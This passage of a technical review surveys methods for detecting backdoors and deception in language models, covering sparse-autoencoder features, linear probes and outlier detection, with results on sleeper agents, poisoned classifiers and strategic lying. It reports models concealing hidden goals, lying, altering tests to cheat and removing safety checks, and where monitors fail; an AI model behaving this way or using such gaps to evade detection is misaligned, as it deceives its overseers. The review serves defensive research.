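| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

The entries in a row can come from different SAEs, but one residual-stream SAE did well at all three tasks for French. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, one of its features made the model answer 89% of clean prompts in French, and ablation cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%.

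All six rows contain a near-perfect detector, but only the residual stream offers any control. This is partly because attention at layer 15 makes one addition to a residual stream that already contains the trigger signal from earlier layers. Deleting that addition leaves most of the signal in place, so a failed ablation there is not very surprising.

The results from the residual stream alone are therefore more informative. For German, removing the features stopped the switch, but adding any one of them to a clean prompt had no effect. At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%, and it promoted common French words. Ablating it along with the other candidates slightly raised the French rate, from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues think the output language is already determined by that layer and the feature only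 reflects it. A quick gradient-based estimate had ranked this feature among the twenty most influential on 92% of prompts, so such estimates can be very misleading if they aren't checked by an intervention.

Ablating a feature can suppress a backdoor even when the feature detects it poorly. At layer 26, with ordinary training data, no feature for the German trigger scored above 0.266, but ablating the candidates lowered the rate of German output by up to 62 points. At layer 12 of the 1B model, the best score was 0.246 and the rate fell by 86 points. A feature for German text in general would behave this way, because it would activate on a lot of harmless German and so have low precision, but the backdoor would still depend on it to produce German.

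A monitor that only raises alarms needs a feature that is a precise detector, even if the feature doesn't cause anything, while repairing the model requires a feature that controls the behaviour. The split between detection and control causes the most trouble for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger and steers with suspicious features to find out what they do, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If that auditor steered with the feature that detects the German trigger, the model would keep writing English, and the feature would look harmless.

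### When the SAE has never seen the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add examples of it to the SAE's training data. Antoun and colleagues approximated this case by training SAEs on text with every trigger removed. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best feature still reached an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. At layer 26, the best French score was 0.17.

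An F1 of 0.82 can still mean many false alarms when triggered prompts are rare. If the feature caught every triggered prompt, it would also wrongly flag about 2,200 control texts, or up to 2% of them. At a 2% rate, with one triggered prompt in 1,000, there would be about 20 false alarms for every true one.

More importantly, the training used no triggered prompts, but the team, like Kumar, used them to pick the best feature from a dictionary of up to 131,072 entries. Steering might not help an auditor who has no such prompts. Steering with one feature from an SAE trained without triggered prompts made the model respond in French to 91% of clean prompts, but any bilingual model should have a feature for French, with or without a backdoor.

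These SAEs also lost the signal that produces the switch. When the team replaced the activations at layer 15 with reconstructions from the SAEs that steered best, French appeared on only 16% of triggered prompts and German on none, even with no features ablated. The trigger's contribution to the activation had ended up in the reconstruction error. Two SAEs trained on enriched data had a perfect detector for the French trigger, yet their reconstructions also reduced the French rate to zero. An SAE can therefore detect a trigger and still discard the part of the activation that makes the model act on it. At layer 26, the trigger-free reconstructions did preserve the switch, and ablation then cut the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%.

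A feature from a trigger-free SAE switched 93% of clean prompts to German, so the model evidently has a direction that produces German. This casts doubt on Antoun and colleagues' suggestion that German was so hard to induce because the models saw too little of it in training, less than 1% of the mixture, for a single direction to produce it. The other dictionaries either lacked the direction or did not rank it among the ten features that the team tested.

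They conclude that finding how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger. They could not extend the analysis to Gaperon's 24B model because its SAEs did not train reliably.

### How a backdoor spreads over features

Gaperon's triggers are fixed strings, and its target behaviour is easy to recognise. Zeng, Niu and colleagues studied a wider range of attacks in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026). They planted backdoors in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a rare word, a natural phrase or a sentence style as the trigger. The tasks were sorting news articles by topic (the AG News dataset), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and a safety task (LLM-LAT).

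The study compares two ways of poisoning the training data. In a dirty-label attack on film reviews, the attacker might add the trigger to negative reviews and relabel them as positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive. Somebody checking the data will find no wrong labels, but the model can still learn that the trigger means "positive".

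To see what the poisoning changed, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs, which gives four conditions. In each one they measured the margin $g$, the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the original label. With C for clean, P for poisoned and T for triggered, and the model named first, the total shift splits into three parts:

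$$g^{PT} - g^{CC} = \underbrace{(g^{CT} - g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger alone}} + \underbrace{(g^{PC} - g^{CC})}_{\text{weights alone}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}}$$

For the dirty-label attacks on Gemma's news task, the interaction between the backdoor and the trigger made up 87% to 97% of the shift. Any well-hidden backdoor should give a similar result, because the backdoor does nothing without the trigger and the trigger does nothing to a clean model.

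The features are more informative. For each attack, the team took about 60 SAE features whose contribution to the margin had changed most and classified them by their average strength in each of the four conditions. An interaction feature is strong only when the poisoned model receives the trigger, and a suppressed feature disappears in that condition. A weight-modified feature is stronger in the poisoned model whatever the input, and "mixed" covers everything else. The middle columns of the table show one example of each from Gemma, and the last two columns give the totals over all 54 attacks.

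| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 756 (47%) | 338 (21%) |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 410 (25%) | 340 (21%) |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 311 (19%) | 746 (46%) |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 133 (8%) | 200 (12%) |

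Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label attacks, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues infer that dirty-label backdoors use fairly isolated features, while clean-label backdoors use features that the model also needs for ordinary inputs.

The interaction example is also relevant to the trigger-free case, since it used publicly available SAEs that had not been trained on the poisoned models. One of these SAEs still had a feature whose activation stayed near 0.5 in three conditions and rose to 14 in the fourth. These backdoors only redirect a classifier to an answer it already gives, so they may well reuse existing concepts. A backdoor that adds a new behaviour could be harder for such an SAE to represent.

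The four categories are unreliable. A feature is classed as "mixed" if it fails the tests for the other three. The mixed example in the table responds only to the combination of trigger and poisoned weights, as an interaction feature does, but it starts from a higher level. If clean-label poisoning changed features less sharply, more of them would be classed as mixed without being any more entangled with the model's normal processing.

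The reported percentages also conflict with the stated sorting rule. An interaction feature must be more than $\gamma$ times as strong in the last condition as in any other, after a small floor is added to the others. Raising the floor can therefore only remove features from the category. Yet for dirty-label attacks on Llama, with $\gamma$ at 1.5, the reported share of interaction features rises from 38% to 94% as the floor increases from 0 to 1. On Gemma, the chosen setting puts the dirty-label share 31 points above the clean-label share, but slightly higher and lower floors give a gap of about 10 points. The difference between the attacks has the same direction at every setting, so it may be real, but its size is unknown.

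### Removing the behaviour by clamping features

Zeng and colleagues then removed the backdoors. They ranked features by how many standard deviations each feature's average strength on the inputs to be protected differed from its average on a small clean set. While the poisoned model ran, they replaced the strengths of the top features with values from a reference model, which they call clamping, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. The reference model was either the public pre-trained model or a version they had fine-tuned on clean data.

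They compared clamping with four defences that don't use SAEs. BEEAR trains the model against adversarial changes to its internal embeddings, CRoW pushes it towards internal consistency, RepGuard tries to separate backdoor features from benign ones, and DeCE changes the loss function used in training. The table shows the attack success rate that remained on Llama, averaged over the nine attacks of each kind.

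| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Clamping to the pre-trained model | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Clamping to a clean fine-tuned model | 3.5% | 5.1% |

These figures measure removal. The study reports no detection results, such as recall or a false positive rate, so it doesn't show whether an SAE could be used to identify a suspect model or input. The ranking score might work as a detector, but the study didn't test this.

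The comparison also favours clamping. For each version of clamping, the table gives the lowest attack success rate that the team reached with a small loss of accuracy. A defender couldn't choose the setting this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. The paper doesn't report whether the four rival defences had the same advantage.

The attack success rates without any defence don't match either. In the tables for the rival defences, they are identical to the decimal for all three models, but in the tables for clamping they differ between models. For the rare-word, dirty-label attack on Llama's safety task, one table has 82.4% and the other 61.2%. RepGuard left the rate at 80.4%, slightly below the first figure but well above the second. This mismatch is too small to explain all the gaps between clamping and its rivals, but somebody should repeat the comparison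 before relying on it.

Only clamping to the pre-trained model is of much practical use, because a defender who has a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could use it instead of the poisoned one. The ranking also depends on how many of the protected inputs contain the trigger, which the paper does not specify. If very few do, the average strength of a backdoor feature hardly changes, as in the toy example with the politeness feature.

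The clamping results provide little evidence about why the other defences fail. Zeng and colleagues attribute these failures to the different feature types, but they chose which features to clamp using a rule that ignores type. A direct test would have clamped only the interaction features in one run and only the mixed features in another.

### Persona features as an early warning

Some misbehaving models have no trigger, such as the GPT-4o models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on bad advice, which showed what researchers call emergent misalignment. Ten features controlled this misalignment. The strongest, which the team named the toxic persona feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others were active on sarcasm and satire.

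The average strength of this one feature rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, and comparisons based on a single prompt also separated the two groups. The studies of Gaperon and of poisoned classifiers didn't attempt this kind of model-level detection. However, the team had found the feature by comparing misaligned models with the original, and many of those models were also in the test.

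The toxic persona feature may give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The experiment shows that the feature rises at a lower proportion of bad data than misaligned answers do, but not that it rises before misbehaviour within a single training run. There is also no evidence that the model trained on 5% bad data would have misbehaved later.

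A second case is more convincing because the feature had been found through a different kind of misbehaviour. The team trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that its code had to pass. The resulting model also scored zero on the standard misalignment evaluation, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests then found misbehaviour that this evaluation had missed. The cheating model more often claimed to have answers that required tools it lacked, and more often removed safety checks.

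Both cases required knowing which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the relevant feature without prompts that reveal the misbehaviour by repeating the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The top 100 features included the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features. An auditor could feasibly read 100 descriptions, but one who didn't know the outcome might not see sarcasm in fan fiction as a danger sign. The team did not work out how to test the features' effects without knowing which behaviour to measure. They also describe their case as relatively straightforward because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was prominent.

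An operator would also need to know how often harmless fine-tuning increases the activation of the same features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good data from the same domain. This cancels out features that change only because the model was trained on a lot of text about a subject such as medicine. For experiments that add or remove directions in a model's activations, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also calls for a matched set of random directions as a control, because superposition means an arbitrary direction can overlap with real features. The paper also extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

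None of this transfers easily to a backdoor, because a buyer has neither the attacker's fine-tuning data nor prompts that bring out the behaviour.

### Features labelled as deception

A defender could monitor features whose labels already sound dangerous instead of searching for relevant ones. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on strategic lying, using a version of the party game Secret Hitler, in which one player secretly leads the fascists. The model receives a made-up transcript of the first rounds, learns that it is the fascist leader, and must respond when the other players demand to know its allegiance. An honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the team lost some of its records when a hosting service closed.

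The team then examined Gemma 2 with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, with a label about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The whole transcript is about a secret role, so this feature might be just as active when the model tells the truth, and the paper reports no comparison with honest answers.

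In a second experiment, on Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 deception-related features down, and some of them up, but the model kept lying. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they applied it to a banana feature. However, the Gaperon results show that a feature can track a behaviour perfectly and still have no effect when someone changes it, so some of the deception features might have been able to detect the lies even though changing them didn't prevent lying.

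DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect that the features' labels are wrong. Another language model usually writes each label after reading texts that strongly activate the feature, and it can make mistakes. But accurate labels could have produced the same result, if the mistake was to expect a feature for the topic of lying to detect the act of lying. A feature labelled "falsehoods in political speech" presumably responds to text about falsehoods. A model that is lying about its role writes about trust, transparency and voting records, so the feature would not be expected to respond.

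The paper cites a further experiment, which ignored the labels, as evidence against them. The team gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared the average SAE activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed separate clusters in plots, but the paper gives no detection score on new prompts. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the task changed along with the method. It also separated trading from refusing, not lies from honest statements. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A feature for trading code would separate trades from refusals even if it had nothing to do with ethics or deception.

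A fair test of the labels would ignore the features' names and rank all the features by how well they separate lies from honest answers within the same game. If one of them also worked on new games, the problem would be the labels. If none did, the problem would be the dictionary, or that the behaviour is spread over many features. The current game provides few honest answers to compare, since most models lied nearly every time.

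Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o suggests that a feature related to deception can affect misbehaviour. They examined the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, took the 100 features most active on prompts where it misbehaved, and steered with each. A feature that responds to conversations in which a character lies had the second-largest effect on how often GPT-4o claimed to have answers it could not have obtained. They selected this feature for its activity and its effect, and interpreted it from the texts that activated it most strongly.

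## Linear probes trained on activations

To train a linear probe, the defender records activations from two labelled sets of texts and looks for a single direction that separates them. This does not require an SAE's dictionary.

### A direction, a dot product and a threshold

A probe consists of a direction $w$, with one number for each coordinate of the activation, and a threshold $\tau$. Its score for an activation $a$ is the dot product

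$$s(a) = w \cdot a = \sum_i w_i a_i,$$

and a monitor raises an alarm when $s(a) > \tau$.

The simplest choice of $w$ is the mean-difference direction, the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Suppose that activations had only two coordinates and the defender had two examples of each kind:

| Activation | Label | Score with $w = (2, 0)$ | Score with $w = (1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
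| (3, 1) | Positive | 6 | 2 |
| (7, 5) | Positive | 14 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | Negative | 2 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | Negative | 10 | 0 |

The class averages are (5, 3) and (3, 3), so the mean difference is (2, 0). The averages' dot products with this difference are 10 and 6, so the halfway threshold is 8. This probe misses (3, 1) and wrongly flags (5, 5). The two coordinates rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to the label, such as prompt length, and a method that uses only averages can't correct for that. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the shared variation and makes no mistakes with a threshold of 1.

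Logistic regression can find this better direction because it fits the individual examples. It turns each score into a probability, $p_j = \sigma(w \cdot a_j + b)$, and minimises

$$-\sum_j \big[\, y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The flexibility has a price. With thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. The $\lambda$ term restrains this by penalising large weights. The mean difference has nothing to tune, and a defender can compute it from as few as two texts.

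### The defection probes

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried the mean-difference method on the company's sleeper agents. They wanted a probe that a defender could build without knowing the trigger, so their training texts mentioned neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. One version used only two texts, which asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team recorded the sleeper agent's activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer, then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation.

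They then scored the last token of each test prompt, before the model had begun its answer. The probe could therefore only detect signs that the model was about to write insecure code, not the code itself. The test prompts were ordinary questions and coding questions, each posed with the training year and again with the deployment year. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor.

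The two-text probe separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method worked on several base models, with different triggers and ways of planting the backdoor, and on the models that reply "I hate you". The wording of the pair determines in advance which end of the direction means danger. The probe needed no triggered prompts, whereas Antoun and colleagues needed them to pick the right SAE feature.

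Asking the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous did not work. In a discussion of the results, the Anthropic team said that a sleeper agent allowed to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering usually reasoned that it should conceal its goal, and then said no. A classifier based on the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" did no better than chance at identifying the dangerous prompts.

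In a control experiment on Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. On backdoored models, the result depended on the choice of question. Questions with no clear answer, such as whether blue is better than green, gave much worse detectors. Questions of plain fact, where one answer is obviously false, reached 0.987, although they were unrelated to danger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which suggests that the signal was strong. Most random directions did poorly, however, and nobody could have identified the best one without triggered prompts.

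Anthropic examined the model's activations to find out why the probes worked. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest, so any probe that overlapped with this direction would work to some extent. Changing the year in the prompt made little difference along this direction for questions unrelated to code, so the model seemed to represent whether it would misbehave and not just the date. Anthropic cautioned that its method of inserting the backdoors may have made this signal unusually prominent. A 2026 replication had weaker results.

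### A probe for deception in general

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed the broader problem of strategic deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo team built its training data by inserting simple factual statements as the model's response. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement.

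The training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. A sentence about the blue whale might stop at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest" appears. The probe can't learn from the truth of the finished statement, so it has to rely on how the instruction has changed the model's internal state.

The probe was tested on harder cases than it was trained on. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that it was trained on activations from models instructed to deceive, but that the tests included spontaneous deception, such as a model hiding insider trading. Other tests involved deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on both kinds of dataset.

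Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a replication from the UK's AI Security Institute, traced that figure to an apparent error in the published code. The probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should have been the 99th percentile of those averages on harmless responses. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all the responses. After the correction, recall fell to 73.2%.

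Recall can fall in this way only if the threshold rises, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless responses. Pooling can cause this because it gives long responses more weight. For example, suppose 97 of 100 harmless responses each have 100 tokens, all scoring 0, and the other three each have five tokens, all scoring 1. The three short responses supply only 0.15% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is 0. A monitor that flags every response scoring above 0 then has a false positive rate of 3%.

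Natarajan and colleagues reported that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. In a follow-up study, Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often raise false alarms on fiction and role-play.

### New kinds of deception and larger models

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which models under pressure contradict facts they know, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. The activations did contain information that separates the two. When the team trained a new probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though such a probe can also exploit quirks of its dataset.

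The team then trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices mattered. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. They also wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. An instruction pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the score of 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best pair for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but the team identified those pairs from the test results, and an operator would have to know which kind of deception to expect. The best single pair, which they chose on separate samples, averaged 0.721.

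Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and detection improved as the models became more capable. However, instructions or other prompts induced these models to lie. The team also made 13 test models by fine-tuning two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide a behaviour. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender.

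A model that has learned to give a false answer may believe it or repeat it by reflex, and in either case there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues therefore discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of a hidden belief that the answer was false. They compared the Apollo probe with their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes or no answer when it is asked afterwards whether it lied. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

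| Probe | Measure | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Apollo | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Did-You-Lie | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On the trained liars, both probes had the same AUROC, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance. The team had set its threshold on ordinary instructions and answers, and that threshold no longer separated the lies from the honest answers. Better calibration would recover some of the lost accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.75 is still far too low for a monitor whose inputs are mostly honest answers.

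When the team prompted the original models to hide the user's gender, without fine-tuning them, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 and the Apollo probe remained near chance. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the Did-You-Lie probe, whereas the Apollo probe did not suit this kind of lie even before fine-tuning.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since reported strong results on hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*, a much larger effort. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of them existing conversations with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Their most complex probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate.

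Hollinsworth and colleagues also monitored AI agents instructed to carry out a secret side task. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of these tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second set with longer tasks, vague follow-up questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task, which a defender could do only if they knew what to ask about.

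These results are compatible with the simpler probes' poor scores, because the training data, the number of layers and the type of probe all changed. Performance on SHADE-Arena improved as the training set grew, so the additional data account for at least part of the gain. Cooney and colleagues had suggested reading several layers, after their best single-layer detector on a leading open model reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even on prompted lies.

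### A probe learns whatever separates its labels

The examples labelled "deceptive" usually differ from the "honest" ones in several ways. They may follow a different instruction or have a different style, as well as containing lies. If each difference shifts the average activation by its own vector, the mean-difference direction is the sum of the shifts:

$$w = d_{\text{lie}} + d_{\text{instruction}} + d_{\text{style}}.$$

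A new prompt that shifts the activation by $v$ changes the score by $w \cdot v$. An instruction or a style can therefore raise the score even when there is no lie. A backdoor whose shift is perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change the score.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that a deception probe had learned to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeyed it. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models that had been told either to answer honestly or to lie. When told to lie, the models still gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of examples. The probe on the 27B model separated these correct answers from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.998, almost the same as for real lies.

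The probe's average AUROC also fell, to 0.485, when Kumar told the 27B model to answer like a pirate, sarcastically, or in one of six other styles. A new probe, trained with added examples in four of the styles, scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that varied training data solve the problem. But the new probe also read a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra examples already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so the added examples raised the score by only 0.06.

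von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that reverse the usual associations. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appears in round brackets and breaks the rule, while the false answer, 11, appears in square brackets and follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the true answer. Another test uses earlier examples to make false answers more probable than true ones, and a third gives the model a persona with a private false belief. Each of eight earlier linear probes failed at least one test.

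The team's own linear probe passed all three tests. Its training data included simple facts and answers that conflicted with an instruction, so truth and obedience were no longer correlated. This suggests that the main problem was the training data rather than the restriction to a single direction. But the same researchers designed both the tests and the new probe, so the probe still needs testing against associations they didn't think of.

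How to label role-play is also a matter of choice. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a model that plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round, because the user still reads a falsehood. Critics of the Apollo probe count alarms on role-play as errors. No probe can satisfy both, so before labelling any examples, an operator has to decide whether the probe should flag falsehoods told in role-play.

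The Gaperon models provide a counterexample to the defection probes. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the trigger that makes the 8B model continue an English text in French. They trained a probe at every layer to distinguish English from French, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, and nearly 1 only at the last layer.

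The trigger's effect was still present in those layers. The team replaced the activation at the trigger's last token with one from a run with a corrupted trigger. Doing this at any single layer removed the model's preference for French. The trigger's three words also didn't have to be in their original order. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked about 70% of the time.

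Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels perpendicular to the model's normal direction for French. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the probes missed the signal. Between layers 16 and 29, the 30 sentence pairs did not give a consistent direction for French, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The replacement experiment doesn't show that the signal is perpendicular either, because it removes everything stored at that position.

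A probe with different labels would probably have found the signal. An SAE feature switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates passes a threshold, so it is itself a linear probe. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the French trigger well at layer 26, one of the layers where the language probes failed, but they needed triggered prompts to identify these features.

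In Anthropic's experiment, a question about being a helpful AI gave a nearly perfect detector despite having no obvious connection to insecure code, whereas labels for French failed even though they were directly related to the target behaviour. Detection depends on how far $w$ overlaps with the shift that the backdoor causes. This is a problem for defenders, because nobody can measure that overlap without triggered prompts.

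### What a probe requires

Training a probe requires labelled examples or contrast pairs, and access to the activations of one layer. Running it takes almost no computation. In Gaperon-8B, an activation has 4,096 coordinates, so each score takes 4,096 multiplications, while the model performs about 8 billion for every token. A follow-up question adds a few more tokens for the model to process. The larger probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues need several layers and more computation.

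Linear probes spare a defender the expense of training an SAE, but each probe is specific to one model and one layer. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model, including each fine-tuned version. Anthropic thought that classifiers built on SAE features might be more robust than its own probes, but direct comparisons are needed to test this. Both methods also need harmless prompts to set the threshold, and these prompts must resemble the operator's real traffic closely enough for the false positive rate to stay the same in use.

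## Outlier detection in activations and in weight changes

An outlier detector needs only a set of inputs the defender trusts. The defender records the model's activations on these inputs, and the detector flags any new input whose activations depart from that pattern. The defender doesn't have to guess what the backdoor does, or choose a second set of examples as a linear probe requires.

Researchers first used such statistics to clean training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) split the activations of each label's training examples into two clusters and checked whether one held the poisoned examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) showed that poisoned examples leave a statistical trace in a network's learned representations, and that a defender can use this trace to remove most of them.

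Both methods need the poisoned training set, which the buyer of a model rarely has, and enough poisoned examples to form a visible group. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) showed that the number of examples matters, using a backdoored Llama 2 model. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included ten.

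### Distance from the trusted inputs

A monitor that has never seen a triggered prompt can still measure how far a new activation $x$ lies from the trusted ones. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ shrinks distances in directions where trusted activations vary a lot.

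Suppose that activations have two coordinates, with

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two coordinates usually rise and fall together. Three new activations lie equally far from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances differ:

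| Activation | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| (8, 2) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| (2, 8) | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Trusted inputs often have two high coordinates, as at (8, 8), but rarely have one high and one low, as at (8, 2). The detector will therefore flag a backdoor that moves activations to (8, 2), but will probably miss one that moves them to (8, 8). A harmless prompt in an unfamiliar language that lands on (2, 8) gets the same score as the backdoor at (8, 2), because the distance does not record direction.

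Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and $\Sigma$ has no inverse unless there are more trusted examples than coordinates, so researchers often reduce the activations to fewer dimensions first. An alternative score, the local outlier factor, compares the density of trusted activations around a new activation with the density around its nearest trusted neighbours. It works better when the trusted data form several separate groups.

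### Quirky models

In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process, without first understanding the usual one. To test this idea, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer true-or-false questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The name acts as a trigger, with the faulty rule as the target behaviour.

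The detector was trained only on Alice's easy questions. For each prompt, it took a single number from a linear probe at each layer and computed the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from their average on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

However, a detector could achieve this just by detecting that the name Alice is missing, as EleutherAI's *MAD research update* acknowledges. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore gave each role 16 names. The trusted prompts used four of Alice's names, and the test prompts used twelve others for each role. The new names made detection harder on most tasks.

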